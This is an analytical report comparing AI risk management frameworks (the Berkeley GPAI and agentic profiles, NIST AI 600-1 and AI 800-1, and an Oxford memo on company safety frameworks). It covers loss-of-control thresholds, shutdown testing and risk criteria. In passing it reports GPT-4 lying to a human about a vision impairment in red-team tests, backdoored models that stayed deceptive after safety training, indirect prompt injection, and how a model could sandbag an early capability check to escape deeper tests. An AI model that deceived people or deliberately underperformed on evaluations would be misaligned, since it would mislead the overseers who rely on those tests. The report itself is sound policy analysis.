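Barrett and colleagues attach the passage to Map 1.5, on risk tolerance, and repeat it under Manage 1.1, on whether to proceed. This is useful in itself, because the passage is unnumbered and easy to miss.

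The profile's guidance on Map 1.5 fills in some of what NIST left open. It says developers should set thresholds that rule out risks with a "substantial probability" of "inadequately mitigated" outcomes that are significant, severe or catastrophic. The thresholds can be numbers or descriptions, and should reflect widely held views of what is unacceptable to society as well as the company's own tolerance. The organisation therefore no longer sets its risk tolerance alone, and outsiders can criticise it by a common standard. For frontier models, whose abilities may surprise their developers, the profile suggests leaving a margin between the worst plausible failure and the threshold, as engineers do in other fields.

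The new wording refers to a "substantial" probability, but nobody has said how large that is. The test in Map 1.5 also covers significant, severe and catastrophic outcomes, while the version repeated under Manage 1.1 covers only catastrophic ones. A company that read only Manage 1.1 would apply the narrower test when making its decision.

The reference to probability also fits awkwardly with Map 5.1, where the team tells developers to weigh the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood, especially if the harm would be irreversible. Suppose one risk has a 1 in 10 chance of killing 100 people, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million. Both have an expected death toll of ten. Under Map 5.1, the second risk deserves at least as much attention as the first. Under Map 1.5, only the first has an obviously substantial probability, so a company could decide that the second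 does not cross its threshold. The team may intend "substantial" to depend on what is at stake, which would be sensible, but the guidance on Map 1.5 does not specify this.

### Loss of control through the four functions

The profile is easier to assess if we follow one risk through the whole document. Loss of control is a good test case because it can begin inside the company, before the model has any customers.

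Under Govern 2.1, the Berkeley profile says that a model's developer should be responsible for assessing and reducing risks from the first stages of development, including in research projects that will never leave the company. The profile also suggests three layers of oversight: the researchers, a separate risk management team, and internal auditors. The researchers report to the chief executive, while the other two report to the board or its committees, so a risk manager who is worried about a launch can tell the board even if an executive wants to go ahead. An excerpt from NIST's Playbook recommends managing testing separately from development. Govern 4.2 adds badly specified goals to the risks that a developer should report.

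The Map additions help developers work out whether the risk applies. Under Map 1.3, developers ask what objective they have given a system and what perverse behaviour it could encourage. The profile's example is a social media algorithm that learns to increase engagement by showing people extremist content. Under Map 5.1, Barrett and colleagues list factors that could contribute to loss of control, with evidence for some of them. In tests before its release, OpenAI's GPT-4 got a human worker to solve an online puzzle meant to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. The testers had given it goals that included gaining power and becoming hard to shut down, but had not told it to lie. In another experiment, Anthropic researchers used backdoors to make models deceptive, and standard safety training failed to remove the deception.

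These cases are some of the best support for treating control as a separate risk, because they concern behaviour that a developer might not find by asking what customers want to do. They do not show how often such behaviour would arise in ordinary use, because the first depended on goals that testers chose and researchers created the deception in the second.

Map 1.5 turns the concern into an example of a threshold. It suggests that a company should not develop or deploy AI agents that meet two conditions. The agents are capable enough, for example at advanced deception, to cause physical or psychological harm, and there is a substantial chance that they will not correctly follow human intentions in ways the company cannot currently prevent or adequately detect. An agent that met only the first condition could still be developed or deployed under this threshold.

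The Measure additions show how hard the second condition is to check. Red-teams can test whether a model is able to copy itself or deceive people, but they may not be able to tell whether it would. Under Measure 2.9, the Berkeley team warns that training can fail in hidden ways, so that a model appears to share its developers' goals when it does not. Interpretability methods, which try to explain what happens inside a model, were not yet good enough to assess this when version 1.1 came out. The team recommends recording the problem in a risk register, a running list of identified risks, and continuing to revisit it. Tracking a risk that nobody can measure is better than dropping it, but tracking alone does not make the model safer.

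The result of the Map 1.5 test then depends largely on who has the burden of proof. If the company must show that its agent is unlikely to depart from human intentions, a highly capable agent would probably fail, because the methods for showing this are inadequate. If somebody else must show that the chance of such a departure is substantial, the same agent would probably pass for lack of evidence. The profile's guidance on Map 1.5 does not specify who has the burden, and a developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer the second reading.

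Most of the Manage additions limit the damage if the earlier steps miss something. Under Manage 1.3, the team suggests that developers give a system only the access it needs and consider banning open-ended learning with live access to the web. Manage 2.4 adds phased release and access through the developer's own interface, which make it easier to spot misuse and withdraw a model. The team is cautious about publishing a model's weights partly because the developer would lose that control.

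These additions cover far more of the problem than the corresponding AI RMF subcategories, which deal with roles, objectives, measurement and deactivation in general terms and do not call for testing self-replication. The profile's written guidance fills that gap, but it is weaker on when the results of such a test should lead a company to stop a project.

### What an addition proves

Only some of the profile's additions fill gaps in the AI RMF, so counting them would not give the number of gaps. The AI RMF's own wording does not cover self-replication tests or training in small steps, so the guidance on these fills clear gaps. The advice under Measure 1.1 not to ignore risks that are hard to measure strengthens an existing point, because the AI RMF already asks organisations to document risks they cannot measure and has a separate subcategory, Measure 3.2, on tracking them.

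Manage 2.3 is one of the high-priority subcategories, but all of its guidance, apart from cross-references to other parts of the profile, comes from NIST. Any gap here is between the short AI RMF text and NIST's longer companion documents. An organisation that already uses the Playbook would learn little from this row.

A lack of new guidance is just as hard to interpret. Barrett and colleagues add nothing of their own to Govern 1.6, on keeping an inventory of AI systems. They may have thought NIST's text was good enough, or that an inventory matters less than other things, or they may have had nothing better to offer. Readers can't tell which, because the profile doesn't grade each subcategory as adequate, partial or missing. It doesn't need to, since it is mainly meant to help developers, but anyone who wants to use it as a gap analysis has to do the grading themselves.

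The method also relies on the same group to choose the risks, judge the framework and write the remedy. If the group overlooked a risk, that risk would be missing from both the list and the additions, and readers could not tell from the profile. The group was also unlikely to conclude that the AI RMF needed no supplement, because it had been proposing one since 2022. The Berkeley team's *Can We Manage the Risks of General-Purpose AI Systems*, published in Tech Policy Press, called for mandatory standards with criteria for unacceptable risk and presented the profile as a contribution to writing them.

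The additions may still be right. Readers can check the most important finding, since the AI RMF's passage on catastrophic risk is short and doesn't define the term. The team also collected comments on its drafts from industry, government, universities and civil society. Using industry practice as a source may even have led the team to understate the gaps, because it had less to adapt where leading companies had no established way of handling a risk. The profile is therefore good evidence that particular subjects were missing from the AI RMF, but weak evidence that the remaining subjects were covered.

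### The retrospective test, limitations and roadmap

For version 1.1, the team applied its draft guidance to new foundation models and published the results separately as the *Retrospective Test Use of Profile Guidance*. A retrospective test can show whether the guidance is clear enough to apply, and possibly where a developer's practice falls short of it. It cannot show whether the guidance would have changed a decision to train or release a model, because the developer has already made that decision. Asking several developers to use the profile before their next release would be a stronger test, particularly if people outside Berkeley judged the results.

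According to Barrett and colleagues, a second companion document maps the profile to other texts, including ISO/IEC 23894, the EU AI Act, the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

The profile's main limitation, which the team acknowledges, is its focus on model developers. A bank or hospital that builds on a GPAI model will need further guidance for its own sector, and the developer will need other standards for matters such as network equipment security. Best practice was also at an early stage, and the team expected it to change a good deal. Some of the legal background in Version 1.1 is now out of date. It describes reporting duties under a US executive order that the government rescinded on 20 January 2025, and it predates the final EU Code of Practice.

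The team describes the open release of model weights as one of its most difficult subjects. Open release lets many more people study and use a model, but the developer cannot take the weights back. As a compromise, the profile advises developers to start with restricted access and publish the weights only if no substantial risks or harms emerge over a sufficient period and they are confident that they can manage the remaining risks. It does not say how long that period should be. The team accepts that this confidence would be particularly hard to reach for the most capable models. In practice, this comes close to advising against releasing those models' weights, at least until testing improves.

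The team listed interpretability methods suited to large models and more guidance on agents as topics for later versions. It also considered adding a score that would combine the factors under Map 5.1 to rate how hazardous a model's impact could be. This could make the thresholds in Map 1.5 easier to apply, although someone would still have to decide which score is too high. Berkeley researchers published a separate profile for agents in 2026.

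## Supplements for generative models, misuse and autonomous agents

NIST itself wrote two supplements to the AI RMF, one on generative AI and one on the deliberate misuse of large models. In 2026 Berkeley researchers wrote another on AI agents. Like the first Berkeley profile, all three can be read as gap analyses, although each had a limited scope.

### Twelve risks of generative AI

Despite its main title, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) is a profile for generative AI, numbered AI 600-1, and not the framework itself. NIST published it in July 2024. It covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse:

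1. CBRN information or capabilities: easier access to knowledge or design abilities relevant to weapons.
2. Confabulation: false content that a model presents with confidence.
3. Dangerous, violent or hateful content, including encouragement of self-harm.
4. Data privacy: leaks and unauthorised use of personal information.
5. Environmental impacts, mostly from the computing that models need.
6. Harmful bias or homogenisation: discrimination, and outputs that are too alike.
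7. Human-AI configuration: people who trust a system too much or too little, or become attached to it.
8. Information integrity: false or misleading content, whether accidental or deliberate.
9. Information security: easier cyber-attacks, and attacks on AI systems themselves.
10. Intellectual property: copying of protected work and exposure of trade secrets.
11. Obscene, degrading or abusive content, including sexual images of children.
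12. Value chain and component integration: third-party data, models or software that nobody has properly checked.

Most of these are everyday harms. Numbers 1 and 9 correspond to two of the four risks in the EU Code, and number 8 overlaps with a third, harmful manipulation. The fourth, loss of control, is not on the list. Under number 6, NIST raises correlated failure, which is not among the Code's four risks, and warns that a foundation model can become a single point of failure for the systems built on it.

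NIST's generative AI profile attaches 212 suggested actions to 49 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories and tags each action with the risks it bears on. The tags give a rough idea of where the effort went. CBRN appears on 31 actions, while information integrity appears on more than 70. This is partly because NIST's public working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from). NIST notes that it may add the other 23 subcategories later, so their absence does not mean that it found the framework's text on them good enough.

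AI 600-1 has tables for all but two of the 11 subcategories that the Berkeley group gives high priority. The missing two, Map 1.5 on risk tolerance and Manage 1.1 on whether to proceed with development or deployment, matter a lot for grave risks. NIST does suggest related actions under Govern 1.3, such as minimum thresholds for approving deployment and a plan to halt work on a system that poses unacceptable risk. An analyst comparing the two profiles row by row would therefore record two gaps that NIST had partly filled elsewhere.

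### What NIST asks about CBRN

NIST's suggested CBRN actions cover most of a model's life. Before building highly capable models, developers should have a test plan and a response policy for CBRN and offensive cyber abilities. They should check training data for CBRN information and remove it where appropriate. They should verify that the system properly handles requests for help with making weapons, regularly test whether people can get around its safeguards, and keep monitoring for CBRN risks after release. NIST also suggests bringing in national security professionals where a system may raise national security risks, and protecting whistleblowers who report a well-substantiated danger to public safety.

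This is far more specific than the AI RMF, which does not single out any type of weapon. But the actions leave the hardest decision to the developer, because NIST suggests using thresholds without proposing any. A company could therefore set one that none of its models will reach. The profile also does not indicate how much help a model would have to provide before the risk counted as unacceptable.

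In 2024 NIST judged the danger modest, citing research in which language models gave little more help than a search engine with planning a biological attack. It was more cautious about biological and chemical design tools (specialised AI systems trained on scientific data) because they might have design abilities that chatbots lack. The language-model research covered systems from 2024 or earlier, so it is poor evidence about current ones. NIST also accepts that testing before deployment may be inadequate and that laboratory results may not carry over to real use.

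### Why loss of control is missing

Autonomous agents appear once in the suggested actions, in a list of security threats that also includes reverse engineering and model theft. These seem to be agents that attack a company's system, not products that the company runs.

NIST explains omissions of this kind by saying that the profile covers risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and not speculative risks from more advanced future systems. That seems reasonable for a document that companies are supposed to apply immediately, but NIST did not follow the rule strictly. It opens its discussion of CBRN with what generative AI may do in the future and accepts that some of those abilities are beyond existing tools. Studies had at least measured the CBRN risk, even if they found little.

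An earlier version of the text shows that the omission was deliberate. The April 2024 public draft of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) included badly specified goals and "deceptive or obfuscating behaviors by AI systems" in its definition of human-AI configuration. It also described the Anthropic backdoor experiment that Barrett and colleagues use.

The final definition omits the draft's references to goals and deception, and the discussion omits the experiment. The remaining text concerns how people react to AI, though an appendix still mentions "misalignment between systems and users" in passing. The sentence that rules out speculative risks is new in the final version.

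NIST may have found the evidence too thin, since Anthropic's researchers had made the model deceptive on purpose. It may also have wanted a shorter document, because the part on actions shrank from 52 pages to 35. The draft marked some subcategories as "foundational", meaning that organisations should treat the actions under them as a minimum, but the final version drops this marking and calls all its actions "suggested". A gap analysis of the final text would correctly record loss of control as missing but would not show that NIST had considered part of the subject and removed it.

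### Misuse of dual-use foundation models

The second supplement, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), or AI 800-1, is narrower and more detailed. The US AI Safety Institute, then the part of NIST that worked on advanced models, released the second public draft in January 2025. Dual-use foundation models are large general-purpose models that perform well, or could easily be modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

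Developers should aim for seven objectives:

1. identify potential misuse risk;
2. plan how to manage it;
3. protect the model from unauthorised access, if necessary;
4. measure the misuse risk of deploying the model;
5. mitigate that risk before deployment;
6. monitor and respond to misuse;
7. disclose how they manage misuse risk.

Developers start before training by studying similar models already in use to forecast what the new one will be able to do. They then write threat profiles, each identifying who might misuse the model, the chain of tasks this person would have to complete, how the model could help with each task, and the harm that could follow. For each profile, they estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

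Threat profiles fill one of the gaps in the AI RMF, which lets an organisation decide which impacts to assess. Each profile must specify a harm and a person who might want to cause it. The developer still chooses which profiles to write, but NIST gives CBRN weapons and automated cyber-attacks as examples, and includes one appendix on chemical and biological misuse and another on cyber misuse.

The testing advice is also more demanding than that in AI 600-1. Developers can use cheap automated tests to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, but if the results are worrying or unclear, they should use more precise and expensive tests. They should get the best possible performance out of the model, for instance by training it further or connecting it to other software, and allow for any remaining difference between their own resources and an attacker's.

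When red teams test the safeguards with a substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as causing the real harm. Then, if skilled testers fail at it, an attacker with similar resources will probably fail to cause the harm.

NIST also says that a developer relying on a model's confidentiality to prevent misuse should build the model only after sufficiently reducing the risk of theft, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises. "Sufficiently" is as vague here as in the AI RMF's passage on catastrophic risk, but this condition is easier to apply because security experts can at least try to break in.

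### What AI 800-1 leaves out

A footnote excludes accidental harm to public safety and smaller, specialised models, although NIST acknowledges that people can misuse many of these models too. Excluding smaller models probably leaves out most biological design tools, which AI 600-1 suggests may help more with weapon design than chatbots can.

The draft is also limited to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it. This prevents developers from treating a model as dangerous for repeating what is in any library. But the baseline includes existing AI models, so it can rise with each release. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of success without any AI, and each of five successive models adds one percentage point. Every developer can truthfully report a marginal risk of one point, but the attacker's chance has risen to 7%. Measuring against a fixed baseline,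 such as the tools available before the first of these models, would show the whole increase.

The guidance treats loss of control oddly. NIST takes its definition of a dual-use foundation model from the 2023 executive order on AI, which lists evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation as one of three examples of dangerous tasks. A model could therefore fall within the guidance because it can escape control, yet all seven objectives concern people who misuse it. AI 600-1 quotes the same definition but stops before the dangerous tasks, so it omits the reference to human control.

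Some of AI 800-1 could be adapted. A threat profile could put the model itself in place of the malicious actor, and the chain of tasks would work in much the same way. The recommended measures against insiders, such as requiring two people to approve access to model weights, might also hinder an agent working inside the company. Other parts would not transfer. NIST tells developers to consider the number of malicious actors, their motives and the other tools available to them, but these factors don't help estimate how likely a model is to depart from its instructions.

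In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. Under AI 800-1, such an incident counts as misuse only if somebody meant to cause harm. Otherwise it is an accident, which the document does not cover.

### Comments on the draft and its present status

The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties, commented on the second draft of AI 800-1 (CDT, 2025). The draft's scope matters in that field because it covers only misuse. If a bank's model rejects loan applicants because of their race, nobody has misused the model, so AI 800-1 does not apply, however many people are affected. For risks outside its scope, NIST refers readers to the AI RMF, AI 600-1 and the White House's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. This is workable for discrimination, which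 AI 600-1 covers at length, but not for loss of control, which AI 600-1 excludes just as AI 800-1 does.

Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomed the draft's expanded guidance for other companies in the supply chain and its greater detail on timelines. The guidance now covers eight groups besides the original developer, including cloud providers, app stores and users.

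The comment period closed on 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The last entry on Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, has the same date and describes NIST as processing the consultation. NIST does not seem to have published a final version. The government rescinded the executive order behind the draft five days after the draft's release, which may partly explain the delay, although the draft also cites a statute and a national security memorandum as grounds.

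AI 800-1 is therefore good evidence of what NIST's specialists thought was missing from the AI RMF in early 2025. Because it is not a finished standard, an organisation cannot rely on it to show that it follows settled US guidance on misuse.

### The Berkeley profile for agents

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, which Nada Madkour, Jessica Newman and four co-authors published in February 2026, starts from the problem that an agent may pose risks without a malicious user to write a threat profile about. According to PPC Land, they argue that approaches centred on the model cannot adequately deal with systems that make independent decisions and generate or pursue sub-goals. In a notice for the launch event, *Introducing the Agentic AI Risk Management Profile*, Bay Area Science adds that agents share many risks with other advanced AI, but that their ability to operate independently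 brings new challenges.

The profile is evidence of a gap in both the AI RMF and the Berkeley group's own profile for GPAI models, which Newman also worked on. The GPAI profile already included a threshold for deceptive agents and advice to limit what a system can access, but thirteen months after its latest version, the group evidently thought that agents needed a document of their own.

Readers can check its premise against the wording of the AI RMF and AI 600-1, which fits oversight, shutdown and delegated authority least well.

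Govern 3.2 of the AI RMF calls for policies that define roles and responsibilities in "human-AI configurations and oversight of AI systems". This fits a chatbot, where a person reads each answer before acting on it. But an agent may take 2,000 actions in a day, and a supervisor who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 16 hours. Somebody therefore has to decide which actions need prior approval, which the agent can take alone, and which should trigger an alert. Govern 3.2 allows such rules but does not call for them. The five actions that NIST suggests under it in AI 600-1 cover independent evaluation, staff roles, acceptable use, user feedback and threat modelling. Elsewhere in AI 600-1, NIST suggests recording when people override a system's decisions, but mainly to find out whether the problem involved content provenance.

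The AI RMF covers deactivating systems in Manage 2.4 and retiring them in Govern 1.7. In AI 600-1, NIST adds protocols to make sure systems can be deactivated, criteria for when to do it, a route for escalating incidents, and a plan for telling the people affected. These are useful, but nearly all of them concern what people do before and after the decision to shut a system down. An agent could have several copies running, tasks half finished, and logins to other companies' services that still work after the main program stops. None of the actions calls for a test of whether a running agent stops when told to, or whether it tries to avoid being stopped. The closest is Measure 2.6, under which organisations demonstrate that a system "can fail safely".

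The general framework has least to offer on delegated authority. An employee who asks an agent to book a trip may let it use her account, which also gives access to payroll records. The agent then has far more authority than the task needs. If it passes part of the job to another company's agent, it is unclear whose permission the second agent is acting on. Govern 2.1 requires roles that are "clear to individuals and teams", but does not provide for a system that holds permissions itself. Govern 6.1 covers third parties, but the actions AI 600-1 lists under it are mostly contracts and supplier checks, which a company completes long before one agent contacts another.

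AI 600-1 describes indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system is likely to retrieve, such as a web page. Security researchers have already used the technique to steal data and run code remotely. The more an agent is allowed to do, the more an attacker gains by hijacking it. NIST correctly treats this as a risk to information security, but an agent with too much authority can also do damage through its own mistakes.

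The wording supports the premise of the agentic profile. The AI RMF's outcomes are broad enough to include agents, so a crosswalk would probably find a match for almost any new provision, but the outcomes give an organisation little help in deciding what to do about an agent.

### The three supplements compared

The table compares the three documents on four concerns. The column for the agentic profile gives only the profile's stated purpose, so readers cannot use it to judge how strong the individual recommendations are.

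| Concern | AI 600-1 (final, 2024) | AI 800-1 (second draft, 2025) | Berkeley agentic profile (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Several of the twelve risks, including CBRN, cyber-attacks and disinformation | The whole subject, but only for large general-purpose models | Agents share many risks with other advanced AI |
| Dangerous capabilities | Tests for CBRN and cyber abilities, with no level set | Forecasts before training and tests before deployment, measured as help to an attacker | The ability to plan and act independently is itself the concern |
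| Autonomy | One mention, as a security threat | Automated cyber-attacks, as a form of misuse | The main subject |
| Loss of control | Deactivation procedures only; NIST cut deception from the draft definition | In the definition of the models, but in none of the objectives | Independent decisions and sub-goals, as risks that model-centred approaches miss |

NIST's two supplements cover misuse far better than loss of control. Together they provide a fairly detailed method for assessing whether a model could help a terrorist, but almost no guidance on assessing whether an agent would obey its operator. The only one of the three supplements written mainly about autonomy comes from a university and has no backing from a government or standards body.

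### The AI RMF and US work on agent standards

NIST has so far supplemented the AI RMF without rewriting it. The crosswalks that INCITS supplied in August 2025 still used the January 2023 text, and no second version of the framework seems to have followed. The framework therefore probably still has the gaps that the supplements address, and an organisation that adopts the AI RMF alone gets none of the supplementary guidance.

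NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, is now responsible for federal work on standards for agents. In early 2026 it was collecting public comments on the security of AI agents, including one from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute. FDD's *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), dated 9 March, calls agents an "inflection point" for the federal government. FDD expects them to raise productivity and speed up the bureaucracy if agencies integrate them properly, but warns against deploying them without due regard for the dangers.

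At that point the US initiative was only a consultation, so it had not yet given developers a standard to follow. It also focused on security, which usually means protecting a system from attackers. Guidance with that scope could deal well with hijacked agents and excessive permissions, but unless the centre widens it, it would deal less well with agents that exceed their instructions without being attacked.

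## Expert comparisons, stage by stage through risk management

The Berkeley and NIST supplements each add to a single framework. A group led from the University of Oxford instead compared general risk management standards with the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) went through risk management stage by stage and recorded what each kind of document lacked. Four months later, in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed the wider literature for unsolved problems.

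### The Oxford memo's sample and scope

The first of these works is a 23-author memo led by Marta Ziosi of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Her co-authors include people from non-profits such as SaferAI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and from organisations involved in standards work, such as the AI Standards Hub and the Standards Council of Canada.

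The memo covers the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta. Ziosi and colleagues picked these five because they are among the most established, and say the choice is not a judgement of quality. The sample probably makes the industry look better than it is, since companies that started later may well have less thorough frameworks.

The other side consists of ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC Guide 51. The group also draws comparisons with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, and several standards on risk assessment techniques.

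The group decided not to examine ISO/IEC 42001 in detail because risk management is only one part of what a management-system standard governs. This keeps the comparison focused but leaves out the certifiable AI standard. ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 are only guidance, so "require" in the memo is usually better read as "recommend". ISO 14971 is the main exception.

### Responsibility, incidents and outside scrutiny

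The standards are clearer than the companies about who is accountable for risk. Under ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, top management is accountable for managing risk, and a separate oversight body is accountable for checking that management does so. Both also stress that the people responsible need adequate resources. The companies usually assign this responsibility to a named person or group, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer or OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Only some mention an oversight body, and most are vague about resources.

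The standards lack advice on fitting these roles to different kinds of company. Frontier AI is the main product of Anthropic and OpenAI, but it is one business among many at Google, Microsoft and Meta. A board that oversees advertising, cloud computing and phones may have little time to review a model's test results.

Incident reporting is a clearer gap, as Ziosi and colleagues found that ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address it. Several developers had at least set up channels for staff to report breaches of their frameworks. Microsoft also used its channel for serious incidents, and Anthropic referred to separate incident procedures. A general standard can perhaps leave the subject to each industry's rules, but frontier AI has few such rules. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues note that mandatory reporting is concentrated in the EU.

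The standards also rarely include third-party assessment. The memo treats it as crucial for frontier AI and notes that OpenAI's framework mentions outside evaluations and "stress-testing". Other developers promise only to seek feedback from outside experts. This is much weaker, because an expert commenting on a company's report has to rely on what the company chose to include.

The standards rarely address independent review, but the 2026 review notes that IEC 31010, on techniques for assessing risk, calls for it to verify and validate a risk analysis. IEC 31010 gives little guidance on how to make a reviewer independent, so a company could probably comply with reviewers it chose itself. According to research that Ziosi and colleagues cite, in many early AI audits called "external", the developer selected and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and in some cases may have been able to veto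 the publication of bad results.

### Risk criteria and the one-in-a-billion limit

An organisation uses risk criteria to judge how serious a risk is and whether to accept it. Under the standards, it sets these criteria before it looks for particular risks. ISO/IEC 23894 lists what to consider when setting them, including how to define and measure consequences and likelihood, how to keep measurements consistent, and how to account for several risks that occur together or in sequence.

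This is a good list of questions, but it contains no criteria. It also comes after a step on scope and context that assumes a known purpose, which a general-purpose model lacks. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that step could still work for a model that a company uses only internally, because the company can see what its staff do. For public models, monitoring after release and contracts with customers could supply some of the missing context.

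Developers use capability thresholds as criteria but seldom justify them. Anthropic, one of the most explicit, explained that it loosely modelled its safety levels on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological agents. The frameworks rarely indicate how far uncertainty affected the choice of threshold. They also don't explicitly link the thresholds to likelihood and severity, so it is unclear whether the fourth level for CBRN weapons represents the same amount of risk as the fourth level for automated AI research.

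An invented example shows why that link matters. Suppose a threshold describes a model that can help a novice make a known toxin. Each year 200 people try to make it, each success injures 50 people, and the model raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. If all 200 can use the model, expected injuries rise from 10 a year to 100. If the developer restricts access so that only 20 of them can, expected injuries rise to 19. The model's capability is the same in both cases, so a threshold based only on capability does not distinguish between them.

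Ziosi and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where the limit is numerical. Failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should occur less than once per billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of nonstop flight by a single aircraft.

The memo presents this as a limit on catastrophic accidents, but strictly it applies to each type of failure separately. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that it comes from an objective of less than one accident per ten million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 different failures could each cause a fatal accident, the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one per billion hours.

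An AI developer copying the method would therefore need an agreed total and a reasonably complete list of the ways its system could cause a catastrophe. Aviation already has both, but nobody has such a list for frontier models.

Other industries also use numerical limits. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues add the example of the UK's limits for nuclear power, and stress that in aviation the regulator sets the limit for everyone.

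| Field | Criterion | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|
| US civil aviation | Less than one per billion flight hours for each type of catastrophic failure | The regulator |
| UK nuclear power | Risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million | The regulator |
| Frontier AI | A capability, usually described in words, that triggers safeguards | Each developer |

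The aviation rule is less purely numerical than the memo suggests. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4* (2024), a regulation of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines an "extremely improbable" failure in words, as one that is not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of a type. The FAA's advice on how to show compliance is voluntary. The memo cites the 1988 edition of that advice, which the FAA cancelled in August 2024 when it published *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

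That newer guidance also describes a case where the FAA does not require a probability. So many things can lead to an evacuation that the agency considers it impossible to determine how likely the various scenarios are. It therefore excludes some evacuation equipment from the probability rules and instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

Chatbot misuse seems closer to an evacuation than to a broken hydraulic line because it depends on what strangers decide to do, so developers may have good reason to describe their thresholds in words rather than numbers. The FAA explains why it makes the exception and specifies what replaces the number. The memo finds this missing from most developers' frameworks.

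### Risk identification: a procedure without a list

The standards supply a procedure for identifying risks but no list of risks. Under ISO 31000, an organisation should consider sources of risk, possible events and outcomes, effects on individuals and communities, and the limits of its own knowledge. An organisation that does this well should miss few risks, but neither this procedure nor the AI RMF singles out weapons.

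Most of the developers have the opposite problem, with frameworks that list a few risks in advance, such as CBRN weapons and cyber-attacks, but contain little on how the company would discover others. OpenAI and Microsoft call their risk assessment "holistic", but Ziosi and colleagues found no clear account of what that involves. Meta came closest to a procedure, with expert workshops that include outsiders and threat modelling that resembles NIST's threat profiles.

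Standards and developers also mean different things by risk. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while ISO 14971 defines it much as Guide 51 does. Developers tend to leave their definition implicit. OpenAI refers to marginal risk, and Microsoft's wording suggests that it also means marginal risk.

OpenAI and Meta both state criteria for including a risk in their frameworks. For OpenAI, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's list is much the same but doesn't require that a risk be measurable. That difference could matter a good deal for loss of control, which is among the hardest risks to measure. The Berkeley profile instead advises developers to keep tracking risks that are hard to measure. The requirement that a risk be instantaneous or irremediable is also narrow, since it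 appears to exclude harms that build up slowly and could in theory be reversed.

Standards bodies have published detailed documents on techniques such as fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works back through the combinations of causes that could produce it. Researchers have hardly explored how well these techniques work for frontier AI. Developers prefer red-teaming, but they use it both to discover new risks and to test safeguards, and rarely explain which purpose a given exercise serves. This is a weakness because testers told to break a particular filter are unlikely to find a danger the filter wasn't built to stop.

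### Risk analysis and the missing early trigger

Risk analysis means working out how a risk could arise, how likely it is and how bad it would be. The standards call for organisations to use several techniques together, examine their uncertainties, and check whether their existing safeguards work. But developers rely heavily on one technique, model testing, and seldom publish the threat models that would help outsiders interpret the results.

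The standards lack a way to decide when a deeper analysis is necessary. Section 6.1 of Guide 51 explains risk analysis in detail but includes no preliminary check for early signs of danger. Microsoft looks for "leading indicators" of dangerous capabilities and runs more thorough tests only if it finds them. Anthropic similarly begins with an initial assessment and follows it, where appropriate, with a comprehensive one.

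This kind of trigger is valuable when new models come out every few months and a proper evaluation takes weeks. It also has a drawback the memo does not discuss, which is that a company that misses the early signs never runs the later tests. The first check therefore has to be sensitive enough to raise some false alarms. The trigger would be weakest against sandbagging, because a model would only have to underperform deliberately on the first check to avoid the later tests.

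Ziosi and colleagues credit the developers with other practices they had not seen in AI risk standards. For example, Google aims to test a model with the kind of software that others are likely to build around it, and Meta considers how it intends to release the model.

Meta chooses its tests partly by looking at comparable models, and Anthropic uses a similar idea to decide whether a model needs a full assessment. The medical device standard ISO 14971 is stricter, requiring a manufacturer that reuses a similar device's risk analysis to first evaluate systematically how the differences between the two devices could affect hazardous situations. The memo found it unclear whether AI developers do this. A small change, such as adding web browsing, can make an old analysis misleading.

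Developers most often leave out the last step, estimation. Their frameworks seldom explain how the company gets from a score on a biology test, for example, to a likelihood or severity. It is also unclear how companies combine the results of different kinds of tests.

### Risk evaluation and treatment

The word "evaluation" can confuse anyone comparing these documents because it has two meanings. AI developers use it for testing a model, which falls under risk analysis in the standards. In the standards, risk evaluation is the later step at which an organisation compares the results with its criteria and decides what to do.

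The memo finds least fault with the standards at this stage. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can choose from outcomes such as doing nothing more, considering treatment, keeping existing controls or analysing the risk further. It should also record the result and have it validated at the appropriate level. Under Guide 51, it should evaluate the risk both before and after it adds safeguards, which separates the choice of safeguards from the decision to release. Microsoft evaluated risk at both points, but Ziosi and colleagues found this less common among the other developers.

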